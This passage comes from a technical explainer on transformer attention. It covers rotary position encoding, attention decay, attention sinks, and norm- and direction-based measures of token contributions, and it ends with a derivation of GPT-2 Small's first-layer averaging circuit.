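where $q^{(n)}$ is the query's $n$th pair. All the cosines equal 1 at $d = r$, and no other whole number of tokens brings every pair back to the same angle. The decay curve is still there, but it now starts from distance $r$ and falls away on both sides.

They also prove that if the entries of the query and key are drawn independently from a standard Gaussian, the expected score is zero at every distance. Rotating such a vector doesn't change its distribution, so distance can't affect the average. In a further test, they fix one random query and one random key, repeat them at every position, and again find no clear decay. Keeping the vectors constant doesn't produce decay, so the decay in the usual demonstration must come from alignment between the query and key.

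These results show that the rotations alone don't impose decay. They don't rule out decay in trained heads, because trained queries and keys aren't random. If a rotary head favours nearby tokens, training has given its queries and keys suitable amplitudes and phases.

### Fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B

To see which frequencies a trained model uses, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of each query and key pair in Gemma 7B, an open Google model with 128 pairs per head. The product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can contribute to the attention score. In every layer, the slowest-rotating pairs were the longest on average. The fastest were prominent mainly in the first and last layers, and in a few heads.

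Those few heads attend by position. In the first layer, head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one. Fast pairs work well for this because a pair that turns by 1 radian per token clearly separates neighbouring positions, while one that turns by 0.0001 radians hardly distinguishes them. Without position encoding, a single head can't do this reliably, because two identical states in a row get the same score and neither can receive more than half of the attention.

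Barbero and colleagues describe Gemma's positional heads as very close to their theoretical construction, in which the query and key line up perfectly at the target distance. The evidence for this is stronger for the head that attends to the current token, whose scores in a short example reached 70% to 81% of the maximum possible for the lengths of the query and key vectors. The previous-token head's scores reached only 18% to 45% of that maximum.

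Slow pairs can carry information about content because their rotation barely disturbs it. One head in Gemma attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token, and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. Fast pairs detect that the apostrophe is directly before the query. A slow pair that turns by about 0.0002 radians per token makes the opening marker the default, adding about 25 to the marker's unscaled score and subtracting about 85 from that of an ordinary token. Over 8,000 tokens, this pair turns by about a quarter of a circle. Calculations from the average vectors in the paper show that its contribution stays positive for the opening marker and negative for ordinary tokens over that whole range. The pair therefore supports an attention sink at almost any distance in Gemma's context.

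In a long enough text, even a slow pair eventually turns far enough to spoil a match. Barbero and colleagues prove this for a head with a single pair, and suggest leaving some pairs unrotated. They tested this by training 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with contexts of 8,192 tokens. The table gives perplexities on held-out text from Wikipedia and from FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers.

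| Position scheme | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Standard RoPE | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| RoPE with base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |
| Slowest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Fastest quarter of pairs not rotated | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters not rotated | 4.530 | 6.511 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated gave the best result on both datasets, but the gain on FlanV2 is under 0.001 and probably noise. The experiment is good evidence that models of this size don't need to rotate their slowest pairs, but weaker evidence that rotating them does harm. Barbero and colleagues lacked the resources to test longer contexts, where they expect a larger benefit.

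Slowly rotating pairs also dominate in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a higher base helps with long texts partly by giving the model more pairs that rotate slowly enough to carry content, in addition to the usual explanation that it slows the decay of attention.

### U-shaped profiles

Attention in some trained models rises again at long distances. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-style models with 125 million parameters on contexts of 512 tokens, using learned position vectors, rotary encoding or KERPLE. Each test input repeated one random token at every position after the opening marker. They averaged the attention scores over 5,000 such inputs and over all layers and heads.

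With all three schemes, the scores followed a U-shape, falling with distance near the query and then rising towards the start of the text. Clustering of related words can't explain this, because every position held the same word. Dilution can't either, because it affects weights and not scores.

For the rotary model, Chen and colleagues traced the shape to dimension pairs with frequencies between $\pi/L$ and $2\pi/L$, where $L$ is the training length. These pairs complete between half a turn and a full turn within the context, so a cosine that starts at its maximum falls to its minimum and begins to rise again. The pairs accounted for much of the pattern early in training and less later. Slower pairs contributed almost the same amount at every distance.

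Rotation can't fully explain why attention rises again at long distances, since the models with learned position vectors and with KERPLE also show the rise but have no rotating pairs. KERPLE's penalty keeps growing with distance, so the rise in that model must come from the tokens' states. In deeper layers, states near the start of the text could differ from later ones and act as attention sinks, even though the tokens are identical. The U-shape could also come from averaging over all layers and heads, if some heads attend locally and others attend to the start, even if no single head has a U-shaped profile.

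Chen and colleagues propose not rotating any pair with a frequency below $2\pi/L$. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma models, this rule would have stopped the slowest 22% of pairs, close to the 25% that worked best there. A 3-billion-parameter model with the change averaged 26.4 on eight benchmarks, compared with 24.2 for standard RoPE. Two very different analyses therefore lead to nearly the same change, which gave some benefit in both cases.

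### Does content matching fade?

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *CoPE*, argue that rotary encoding weakens content matching itself. They compare a random key with a similar key, which is a copy of the query plus noise with an average of zero. If the entries of the query and the random key are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the similar key's expected advantage in the unscaled score is

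$$2\sigma^2 \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} \cos(\omega_n d)$$

This is the same sum as for aligned queries and keys. The decay that Su and colleagues presented as a benefit therefore also makes it harder for a head to pick out a relevant word far back in the text. The result is consistent with Barbero and colleagues' proof about random vectors, because they drew the query and key independently, whereas a similar key is aligned with the query on average.

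Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the slow pairs. In Llama-3-8B, 29 of the 64 pairs never completed a turn within the 8,192 tokens of the initial training context, so longer texts rotate them to angles that did not occur in that training. This can't explain the decline between 10 and 100 tokens, where the sum falls mainly because of pairs with frequencies between about 0.1 and 0.01, and the slowest pairs keep it from falling further. The formula also gives every pair the same weight. In Gemma the slow pairs have the largest norms, so content matching should fade more gradually than the formula predicts.

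Their method, CoPE, phases out the slow frequencies gradually. They argue that an abrupt cutoff leaves ripples in the scores that shrink only in proportion to $1/d$. After training with contexts of 64,000 tokens, they compared the methods on tasks of that length:

| Task | Standard RoPE | Abrupt cutoff | CoPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 11.1 | 6.9 | 30.9 |
| Question answering | 7.7 | 10.3 | 15.1 |

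The low summarisation score for the abrupt cutoff conflicts with Barbero and colleagues' finding that leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated did no harm. The two tests differ in context length and in what they measure. Perplexity depends heavily on nearby words, so a model could keep a good perplexity and still lose information from distant tokens. Perplexity rose in the Gemma experiment when 75% of the frequencies were removed, although Li and colleagues cite the experiment as showing lower perplexity with either 25% or 75% removed.

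Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, locate the problem in the fast pairs as well. Their analysis allows any amplitudes and phases, so it applies directly to the queries and keys of trained models. They define two ways in which a head can fail:

- In semantic reversal, a query prefers one key to another when both are at distance 0, but prefers the other key when both are at some greater distance.
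- In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one token changes its score too little to distinguish the two positions.

Suppose one key's score exceeds another's by $2\cos(0.01d)$ at distance $d$. At distance 0, the first key gets 7.4 times the second key's weight. The advantage disappears at 157 tokens, and at 314 tokens the second key gets 7.4 times the first key's weight. If the frequency were 0.0001 instead, the first key's advantage would last for more than 15,000 tokens, but moving either key by one token would barely change the weights.

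Across a long text, the fast pairs' combined contribution behaves like random noise with an average of zero. Making these pairs stronger helps a head tell neighbouring positions apart but increases the risk that its preference between keys will reverse. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, beyond some length a head with a given preference must either fail to tell neighbouring positions apart or reverse that preference.

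Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mostly from reversals and retrieval tasks mostly from insensitivity. Rescaling the fast pairs without further training raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though a typical gain would be smaller.

Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues seem to disagree about which pairs cause problems because they measure different things. Li and colleagues measure the expected score, which averages over many queries and keys. At long distances, the fast pairs' contributions to this average nearly cancel, so what remains depends on the slow pairs. Wu and colleagues follow particular queries and keys as the distance changes, so the fast pairs' fluctuations matter. Both problems could exist in the same head. It is unclear which does more damage in practice, because neither comparison includes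 both remedies in the same model.

Queries and keys may also be aligned less often than the decay argument requires. Shen, Yin and colleagues report in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?* that decay breaks down beyond the training length, and suggest that this is because many queries and keys form obtuse angles. The cosine of an obtuse angle is negative, so further rotation will eventually raise it.

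### How much attention goes to selecting positions

Attention can provably peak at any distance, but finding where it peaks in trained heads requires measurement. Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, searched Qwen3-4B for heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, using 1,024 tokens of ordinary text. In the best previous-token head, 98.5% of queries gave their highest weight to the token at distance 1. The corresponding figure was 56% in the best head for distance 2 and only 7% in the best head for distance 10.

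Barbero and colleagues' construction works as well for distance 10 as for distance 1, so the rotations don't explain the short range. The reason may be the text itself, since the token exactly ten places back is rarely more useful than its neighbours. At much longer distances, numerical precision may also matter. *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE* (Jerad, Svete et al., 2026) shows that with finite precision, a rotary transformer can look back by a fixed number of tokens only within a bounded range. In the paper's experiments, standard RoPE acted more like a limited preference for nearby tokens and could impair performance on tasks that need distant ones.

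In the previous-token head, Ge and colleagues found that the fastest-rotating pair produced the peak at distance 1. The pairs with the largest amplitudes rotated very slowly and added nearly the same amount at every distance. They conclude that selecting positions uses substantial attention capacity, because a whole head does little more than shift information by one token. They do not estimate the share of heads or pairs involved across the model, so the total capacity used is unknown.

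*LeRoPE* (2026) also identifies a small part of the frequency range, a single band that came to make a large, strongly positional contribution to the scores when models learned their own rotation frequencies. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) offers a broader measure, which uses a head's weights to compare the parts of its score that do and don't change with distance. This measures the head's capacity to use position, but a head with high capacity may still ignore position on a given text.

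### An approximate kernel for rotary heads

Ge and colleagues obtained the previous-token head's curve by averaging its queries and keys before rotation. The same method gives an approximate positional kernel for any rotary head. Take the amplitudes $\bar A_n$ and phases $\bar\phi_n$ from the average query and the average key:

$$\bar s(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}} \sum_{n=0}^{h-1} \bar A_n \cos(\omega_n d + \bar\phi_n)$$

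Applying the softmax to these scores gives the kernel. The kernel describes a head well if the head's queries are similar to each other and its keys are close to their average, at least in the pairs that turn noticeably over the distances of interest. The previous-token head in Qwen3-4B appears to meet this condition, since its averaged curve peaks at the distance where almost all of its real attention falls. Ge and colleagues also report that the terms add up to the directly computed score within $3 \times 10^{-13}$, but this only checks the arithmetic for the averaged vectors.

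In a rotary head, a token's content factor can change with distance because the model rotates the content part of the key along with the rest of it. The approximation that this factor is constant therefore fails when tokens' keys differ from the average key in dimension pairs that rotate substantially.

A kernel computed from the average query and key can badly misrepresent how attention changes with distance, as the earlier example of semantic reversal shows. If half of the keys contribute $\cos(0.01d)$ to the score and the other half contribute $-\cos(0.01d)$, the average key contributes nothing and the kernel is flat. Yet one group loses attention over the first 314 tokens while the other gains it, so no single kernel describes both. Similarly, in a head that matches similar words, the average query and key may be almost unrelated even though the score for a matching word falls with the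 logarithm of distance.

The effects of position and content can also depend on each other within one head. Ge and colleagues tested this in FLUX.2, an image generator in which some pairs don't rotate between image tokens. Its eight most local heads gave 93% of their attention to neighbouring tokens. They gave 19% with only the fastest-rotating third of the pairs on each axis, and 5% without those pairs. Combining the fast pairs with the unrotated ones raised this to 78%. In these heads, a preference for nearby positions has little effect until content has ruled out most of the other tokens.

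To check whether a head's decay depends on what the tokens are, one can compute separate kernels for different groups of keys, such as common words, names and punctuation. If the kernels have similar shapes, their average fairly describes how the head weights positions.

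## What value-output vectors add to the attention weights

Positional kernels and distance profiles describe where a head attends, but they don't measure how much each token adds to the head's output. Token $j$ adds $a_{ij}u_j$ to the output at position $i$, where $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $u_j$ is the token's value-output vector. A heavily attended token therefore adds little if its vector is very short.

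### Weight times length

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of this product:

$$\|a_{ij}\,u_j\| = a_{ij}\,\|u_j\|$$

They call the method norm-based analysis. They used 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs to test it on BERT-base, a model trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. BERT's input format adds a marker at the start and a separator after each paragraph.

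Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT gives the separators a lot of attention, yet changing that attention hardly affects its predictions. Norm-based analysis explains this, because the separators' value-output vectors are short where their weights are high. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for commas and full stops. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so weight and length are almost unrelated among ordinary words.

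Rarer words also had longer vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the average length of its vectors was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words mainly through shorter vectors.

A German-English translation model allowed a more independent check, because human annotators had already marked which words correspond. When the researchers matched each English word with the German word that had the highest attention weight, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8%. Choosing the German word with the largest product of attention weight and value-output vector length lowered it to 25.0%.

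### The state that attention adds to

In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) extended the method to the residual connection, which adds the heads' output to a token's existing state. They split the result into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. Their mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of the two lengths.

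| What the calculation includes | Average mixing ratio in BERT-base |
|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% |
| Weights and value-output vectors | 85.2% |
| The residual connection as well | 22.3% |
| Layer normalisation as well | 18.8% |

Earlier work assumed that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which would put the ratio near 50%. The actual ratio was lower: 37% in the smallest BERT model and 15% in the largest. This is partly because the value-output matrices tend to shrink their input vectors, by about 12% on average in BERT-base, and partly because so much attention goes to tokens with short vectors.

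A distance profile therefore describes how a head divides up an update that may be small compared with the state it changes. A small update can still matter, because every layer adds another and much of the existing state may be irrelevant to a given prediction. The figures also come from BERT-style models, which apply layer normalisation after attention, whereas GPT-2 applies it before.

### Short vectors at attention sinks

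Recent measurements in language models of GPT-2's general type show the same cancellation at attention sinks. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, compared the lengths of value vectors in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the median head, the first token's value vector was 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as a typical one, depending on the model. They measured the vectors before applying the output matrix $W_O$, which could change the ratio somewhat.

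*Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) accounts for both $W_O$ and the vectors' directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token received 70.8% of the attention but supplied 14.2% of the attention output. The paper lists identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one of the rows may be a copying error. The gap was smaller in a 1-billion-parameter model, where the figures were 63.2% and 24.3%.

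Short vectors don't always make a sink negligible. For each query, Mudarisov and colleagues recorded which token had the largest product of attention weight and vector length. This was most often the first token in about 51% of Gemma-7B's heads and 60% of Llama-3.2-1B's. In Llama-2-7B, no single token predominated in about 70% of heads, and the largest product usually belonged to a token other than the first or the current one.

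Sinks can also form in the middle of a text, and leaving out the first token does not remove them. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes tokens more than 1,000 positions into a text that became sinks only after layer 22 of DeepSeek-14B, when their value vectors also became shorter. These late sinks are weak or absent in small base models, so they are probably not a concern for GPT-2 Small.

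In models that process images, some sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found two groups of sinks in the image model DINOv2-G. Sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them did almost nothing. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every token. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports a similar contrast in models that combine images and text. In most of them, sinks within the image received 29% to 77% of the attention given to the image but contributed only 3% to 16% of the output's length. The exception was Gemma-4's sliding-window layers, which can't attend back to the start of the text and whose image sinks have values of ordinary size. Both kinds of sink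 have similar attention patterns, so telling them apart requires measuring the vectors.

### A contribution profile

Replacing each weight in the distance profile with weight times length gives a contribution profile:

$$c_h(d) = \text{average of } a^{(h)}_{ij}\,\|u^{(h)}_j\| \text{ over all pairs with } i - j = d$$

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

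$$c_h(d) = p_h(d)\;\overline{\|u\|}(d) + \text{Cov}_d\big(a, \|u\|\big)$$

where the average length and the covariance both cover the pairs at distance $d$. A token's vector is the same whichever later token attends to it, and in a long text almost the same tokens occur at distance 5 as at distance 50. The average length therefore barely changes with distance, except at the far end, where only the first few tokens of the text remain. Elsewhere, the two profiles can differ in shape only if the head selects longer vectors at some distances than at others.

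Suppose that half the tokens at every distance are common words with vectors of length 1, and half are rare words with vectors of length 11. The head attends to common words only when they are close, but keeps attending to rare words further back:

| Distance | Weight on each common word | Weight on each rare word | Average weight | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
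| 5 to 29 | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The average weight falls to a fifth, while the average contribution stays the same. The weights over all 30 tokens sum to 1.

The invented lengths are extreme but possible. In BERT's most variable head, Kobayashi and colleagues found lengths from 0.96 to 12.66. Lengths typically varied much less within a head, with a standard deviation of 22% of the mean, and Mudarisov and colleagues found that lengths other than the sink's were nearly constant within each head. If all lengths lay within 22% of the mean, the ratio of contributions at two distances could differ from the ratio of weights by a factor of at most 1.56, whereas GPT-2's average weight falls tenfold between 5 and 50 tokens. Differences in length are therefore unlikely to cancel the decay among ordinary tokens, although this estimate relies on general spreads in length, not on contributions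 measured at each distance in GPT-2.

Vector length makes a larger difference for sinks. In the earlier example of a 512-token text whose first token takes half of every query's attention, the sink added 0.042 to the average weight at distance 500. If the sink's value-output vector is a tenth as long as the others, it adds 0.0042 to the contribution profile, in units of the other vectors' length, and most of the artificial rise at the far end disappears.

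### Vectors that cancel or reinforce each other

The lengths of the contributions don't show whether they point in the same direction. If a head gives half its attention to a token with the value-output vector (1, 0) and half to one with (−1, 0), each contribution has length 0.5, but the head's output is zero.

Cunningham and Cirone account for this by measuring how far each contribution points along the output. For a single head with output $o_i$, a token's contribution weight is

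$$\frac{a_{ij}\,\|u_j\|\cos\theta_{ij}}{\|o_i\|}$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the token's vector and the output. These values sum to 1 over the tokens, like attention weights, but a token that opposes the output has a negative value. A second version uses the combined output of all the heads in a layer.

With the second version, the researchers tested how much of the variation in contribution weights each factor could explain in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention alone explained 45%, attention times length 58%, and attention times direction 83%. Some of this agreement follows from the definition of the contribution weight, which is a product of these factors, but the comparison still suggests that direction matters more than length for ordinary tokens.

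Their deletion experiments are better evidence. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked tokens by each measure, set some of the value-output vectors to zero and recorded the change in perplexity. Contribution weights were best at finding both the tokens whose removal did the most damage and those whose removal did little. Attention times length was second best and attention alone was worst. The researchers protected sinks from removal in the main tests, so the advantage doesn't come merely from recognising that sinks have short vectors.

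Direction also changes the picture of what sinks do. In both Cunningham and Cirone's measurements and those of Mudarisov and colleagues, the first token's vector tends to point slightly away from the others, with a cosine similarity of about −0.1 to −0.2. Suppose the other tokens' vectors average (1, 0), the sink's vector is (−0.2, 0), and the sink receives a share $\alpha$ of the attention. The first entry of the output is then

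$$(1-\alpha) - 0.2\alpha = 1 - 1.2\alpha$$

In the idealized case where the value-output vectors are exactly opposed, the head's output is zero when the sink gets 83% of the attention, even though other tokens get the remaining 17%. Real vectors are only partly opposed, so the output shrinks but doesn't reach zero.

Findings differ somewhat on how much this opposition matters. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30 of the Llama model, perplexity rose steadily. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports little harm from setting the first token's value to zero in heads that give it more than 75% of their attention on average. Both results could be right, because heads that give nearly all their attention to the first token have little other output to cancel, while heads that divide their attention more evenly may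 depend on that cancellation.

### What a broad kernel averages away

Cancellation is especially important in slowly decaying heads, because they combine the vectors of many tokens. Suppose every value-output vector in a passage is the sum of a part $s$ that all the tokens share and a part $r_j$ that is particular to token $j$:

$$u_j = s + r_j$$

The weights sum to 1, so the shared part passes through the head unchanged:

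$$\text{output}_i = s + \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, r_j$$

If the particular parts are independent, average to zero and have a typical length $\rho$, the cross terms vanish on average when the sum is squared. This leaves

$$\text{average of }\Big\|\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, r_j\Big\|^2 = \rho^2 \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}^2 = \frac{\rho^2}{N}$$

The parts of the value vectors particular to each token together shrink to $1/\sqrt{N}$ of their original size, where $N$ is the effective token count, calculated here from the attention weights. With equal attention to $m$ tokens, the factor is $1/\sqrt{m}$, as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) proves for a single entry of the value vectors. *Token Sample Complexity of Attention* (2025) proves that the output also converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent tokens when attention depends on their content.

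The similarity between vectors gives a rough estimate of the shared part's size. If all the vectors have length 1 and their average pairwise cosine similarity is $c$, then $s$ has length $\sqrt{c}$ and the particular parts have length $\sqrt{1-c}$. Cunningham and Cirone found a similarity of about 0.2 between ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, which gives lengths of 0.45 and 0.89. The table applies these lengths to the kernels from earlier, assuming that content doesn't alter the weights.

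| Kernel | Effective token count | Shared part | Particular parts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Exponential, decay length 2 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Proportional to 1/(d+1) | 28 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Exponential, decay length 50 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Equal over 500 tokens | 500 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

In a single token's vector, the particular part is twice as long as the shared part. After averaging with a decay length of 50, the shared part is five times as long as the rest. This balance depends on the similarity, and Mudarisov and colleagues found median similarities of about 0.1 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in Gemma models. At those values, the two parts would be equally long at effective token counts of 9 and 1.5, respectively.

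The shared part may include the passage's topic or language. The six slow heads that summarise recent text in GPT-2's first layer have kernels suited to capturing these. But some of the shared part could be the same in every text and so carry no information about the passage. The similarity of 0.2 includes both kinds of content, so 0.45 is an upper limit on the informative share. Subtracting each head's average vector over many different texts before measuring similarity would separate the two.

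Many features of a text lie between these extremes. For example, a feature might stay constant within each 20-token sentence but be independent from one sentence to the next. With a decay length of 50 and the query at the end of a sentence, this feature keeps 44% of its size on average, compared with 10% for a feature that changes at every token. A broad kernel therefore smooths a text, weakening features more the faster they vary from token to token.

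Li, Boduljak and Zhou tested the averaging effect in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025). They fed the model 100 sequences of each length and measured how much one entry of the attention output varied between sequences. With random tokens and no position information, the standard deviation fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for sequences of $n$ tokens, as the argument predicts. It also fell clearly for real sentences, although their words aren't independent. In a head with a fixed exponential kernel, the decline should level off once the text is much longer than the decay length, because the effective token count stops growing.

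*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) covers the opposite extreme, the first token. This token can attend only to itself, so its effective token count is 1 and its output is not an average of several value vectors. With random tokens in Llama-2-7B, the variance of the first-layer attention output was much higher at the first position and dropped sharply after it. The paper describes this difference as one origin of the attention sink.

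The argument doesn't apply to a token that stands out by its content. If a rare name's content factor is large enough for it to receive 30% of the attention, 30% of its particular part reaches the output, however broad the kernel is.

### What later components read

Knowing a head's exact output isn't enough to tell which contributions matter. Elhage and colleagues point out that heads and feed-forward networks read the residual stream through their own matrices, so each responds to some directions and not others. They multiply one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix to get "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, leaving aside the rescaling by layer normalisation.

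In the earlier example of "boats leave early", the word "boats" made the longest contribution, (0.900, 0). A later component that read only the second entry would get nothing from "boats", 0.245 from "leave" and 0.665 from "early". For a component that reads along a direction $w$, the relevant profile is the average of

$$a_{ij}\,(u_j \cdot w)$$

at each distance. Two components can have very different profiles for the same head, and neither needs to resemble the profile of lengths.

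A component that reads a head's output along one direction can also recover some of what averaging blurs. In a head with a decay length of 50, the current token gets about 2% of the attention, so its particular part has a length of 0.018 in the output. The other tokens' particular parts have a combined length of about 0.09. If they spread evenly over the 64 dimensions that a GPT-2 head can write to, they contribute about 0.011 along any one direction, so a component tuned to the current token's direction could detect it. For a token 50 places back, the particular part is about 0.007, which is below that background. Real vectors don't spread evenly, so the actual distance at which a token can be detected could be longer or shorter.

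Feed-forward networks complicate the measurement because they are nonlinear. They receive a state that already mixes several tokens' contributions, and they can amplify one token's contribution while suppressing another's. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, estimated this effect in models including the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. They divided each network's output among the input tokens using integrated gradients, a method that adds up the output's sensitivity to each input as the inputs grow from zero to their actual values.

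They then compared the ranking of contributions before and after each component, scoring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. In GPT-2, the average change was 0.15 for the feed-forward networks and 0.38 for the layer normalisation before them. Layer normalisation can reorder contributions because its learned scales stretch some entries of a vector more than others. The residual connection around each feed-forward network partly offsets these changes by adding back the state from before the layer normalisation. A contribution profile measured at a head's output may therefore differ from the one that reaches the next layer, even with no further attention in between.

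## How GPT-2 averages recent text

In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, a group of heads can be traced from their kernels to the neurons that receive their output. Gibson argues that six heads with slowly decaying kernels (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) together compute a weighted average of recent tokens, and calls the combination the contextual circuit. The circuit excludes head 1, which also has a slowly decaying kernel but attends mainly to copies of the current token.

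This is easiest in the first layer, because each token's state there depends only on its own identity and position. A head's output is a sum of terms, one per token, but the head divides every term by the same softmax denominator, which depends on all the tokens in view. If the denominator were constant, a table could list what each word in the vocabulary contributes, whatever the surrounding text. Gibson argues that the denominator is nearly constant, so we can fix its value for each head and merge the six heads into one.

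### A nearly constant denominator

When the kernel weights sum to 1, a head's denominator is the kernel-weighted average of the content factors:

$$D = \sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij}\, c_{ij}$$

To estimate how much $D$ varies, Gibson fixes the query token and its position, and treats all the other tokens as independent random draws from one distribution. The variance of a weighted sum of independent draws is the variance of one draw times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 1 divided by the effective token count $N$, so

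$$\text{Var}(D) \approx \text{Var}(c) \sum_{j} \kappa_{ij}^2 = \frac{\text{Var}(c)}{N}$$

Suppose the content factors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the kernel is exponential with a decay length of 50, which gives an effective token count of 100. The standard deviation of the denominator is then $0.5/\sqrt{100} = 0.05$, or 5% of its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the denominator differs from its average by more than 15% in at most 11% of cases.

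The table shows the same calculation for other kernels. It includes decay lengths of 17 and 50 because a decay "over about 50 tokens" could mean either.

| Kernel | Effective token count | Variation in the denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, decay length 2 | 4 | 25% |
| Exponential, decay length 17 | 34 | 9% |
| Exponential, decay length 50 | 100 | 5% |
| Equal over 500 tokens | 500 | 2% |

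A broad kernel isn't enough to keep the denominator stable if the content factors vary a lot. Heads 6 and 9 have very similar kernels, but the content factors are fairly even across words in head 9 and much larger for some words than others in head 6, so head 6 has the less stable denominator.

Real words aren't independent either. If similar content factors came in blocks of five tokens, an effective token count of 100 would behave like a count of about 20, and the variation would rise from 5% to 11%.

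Differences between texts are a more serious problem, because averaging over more tokens doesn't remove them. Suppose a head gives stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") a content factor of 1.5 and all other tokens 0.5. In prose where half the tokens are stop words, the content factors average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the example above. In program code where only a tenth are stop words, they average 0.6, so the denominator will settle 40% lower than it does for prose, however broad the kernel is.

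The argument therefore also requires the average content factor to be similar across texts. This could happen without special training. If a head's content factors don't depend on topic, an article about football and one about chemistry will have similar averages even though they use different words.

Gibson checked this by placing "the" at position 512 in 1,000 texts from OpenWebText and calculating each head's denominator. The values clustered around a central value, more tightly in some heads than in others. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most because their denominators depend on the number of nearby stop words. Programming texts produced outliers in heads 6 and 8. Denominators were also moderately stable from one position to the next within a text, though a Java program stayed at an unusual level in head 2. The evidence for stability within texts is weaker because Gibson plotted only a few.

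In earlier work, Gibson estimated that for prose with a typical mix of words, treating the denominators as constant causes an error of at most about 25% in the worst heads, 6 and 8. The error in the idealised example is 5%, and most of the difference probably comes from the mix of words in each text.

### Freezing the denominators

The weights alone can't supply the denominators, because these depend on the kind of text the model is reading. Gibson therefore takes them from a single "calibration text" with a typical share of stop words, again using "the" as the query at position 512. This gives six numbers, one for each head. With head $h$'s denominator fixed at $D_h$, its attention weight on a token $t$ at position $j$ becomes

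$$a_{ij} \approx \frac{\kappa_{ij}\, c_h(t)}{D_h}$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the other tokens in the text.

If a head's true denominator is 0.6 and the frozen one is 1, the approximation gives every token 60% of its true attention weight. The head's output then has the right direction but is too short. But the six heads can have different errors, so the direction of their combined output may be slightly wrong.

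Roughly the first 50 to 100 positions of a text need separate treatment, because denominators recorded at position 512 don't suit them. The end-of-text token that opens each input has a large content factor, which raises the denominators at these early positions and weakens the heads' summary of the other tokens. If a head gives half of its attention to the end-of-text token, the summary has half its usual strength.

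This step also makes two smaller approximations. It computes each token's value-output vector with the query's position vector instead of the token's own, which makes little difference for nearby tokens. It also uses a fixed scale for each query token and position in the layer normalisation before the feed-forward network.

The split into position and content misplaces about 5% of the attention, which adds its own error. Gibson bounds this error by the share of misplaced attention times the gap between the largest and smallest contributions any token could make. If a head's tokens contribute between −1 and 3 to a neuron's input, misplacing 5% of the attention changes the total by at most 0.2.

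### One kernel for six heads

The six kernels average over similar stretches of text, so Gibson replaces them with a single median kernel. The kernel weight is then a common factor, and the heads' contributions for each token simply add up. For a neuron that reads the residual stream along a direction $w$, the input from the six heads is approximately

$$\sum_{j \le i} \kappa_{ij}\, g(t_j), \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{\sigma} \sum_{h} \frac{c_h(t)\,(u_h(t) \cdot w)}{D_h}$$

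Here $\sigma$ is the scale of the layer normalisation before the feed-forward network, and $u_h(t)$ is the value-output vector of token $t$ in head $h$. For a given neuron, query token and position, $g(t)$ is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary.

With a flat kernel, this sum would be a bag of words, which depends on how often each word occurs but not on the order. In GPT-2, the weights decay slowly with distance. If the decay length is 50 tokens, swapping two neighbouring words changes their weights by only about 2%, so the sum is nearly the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

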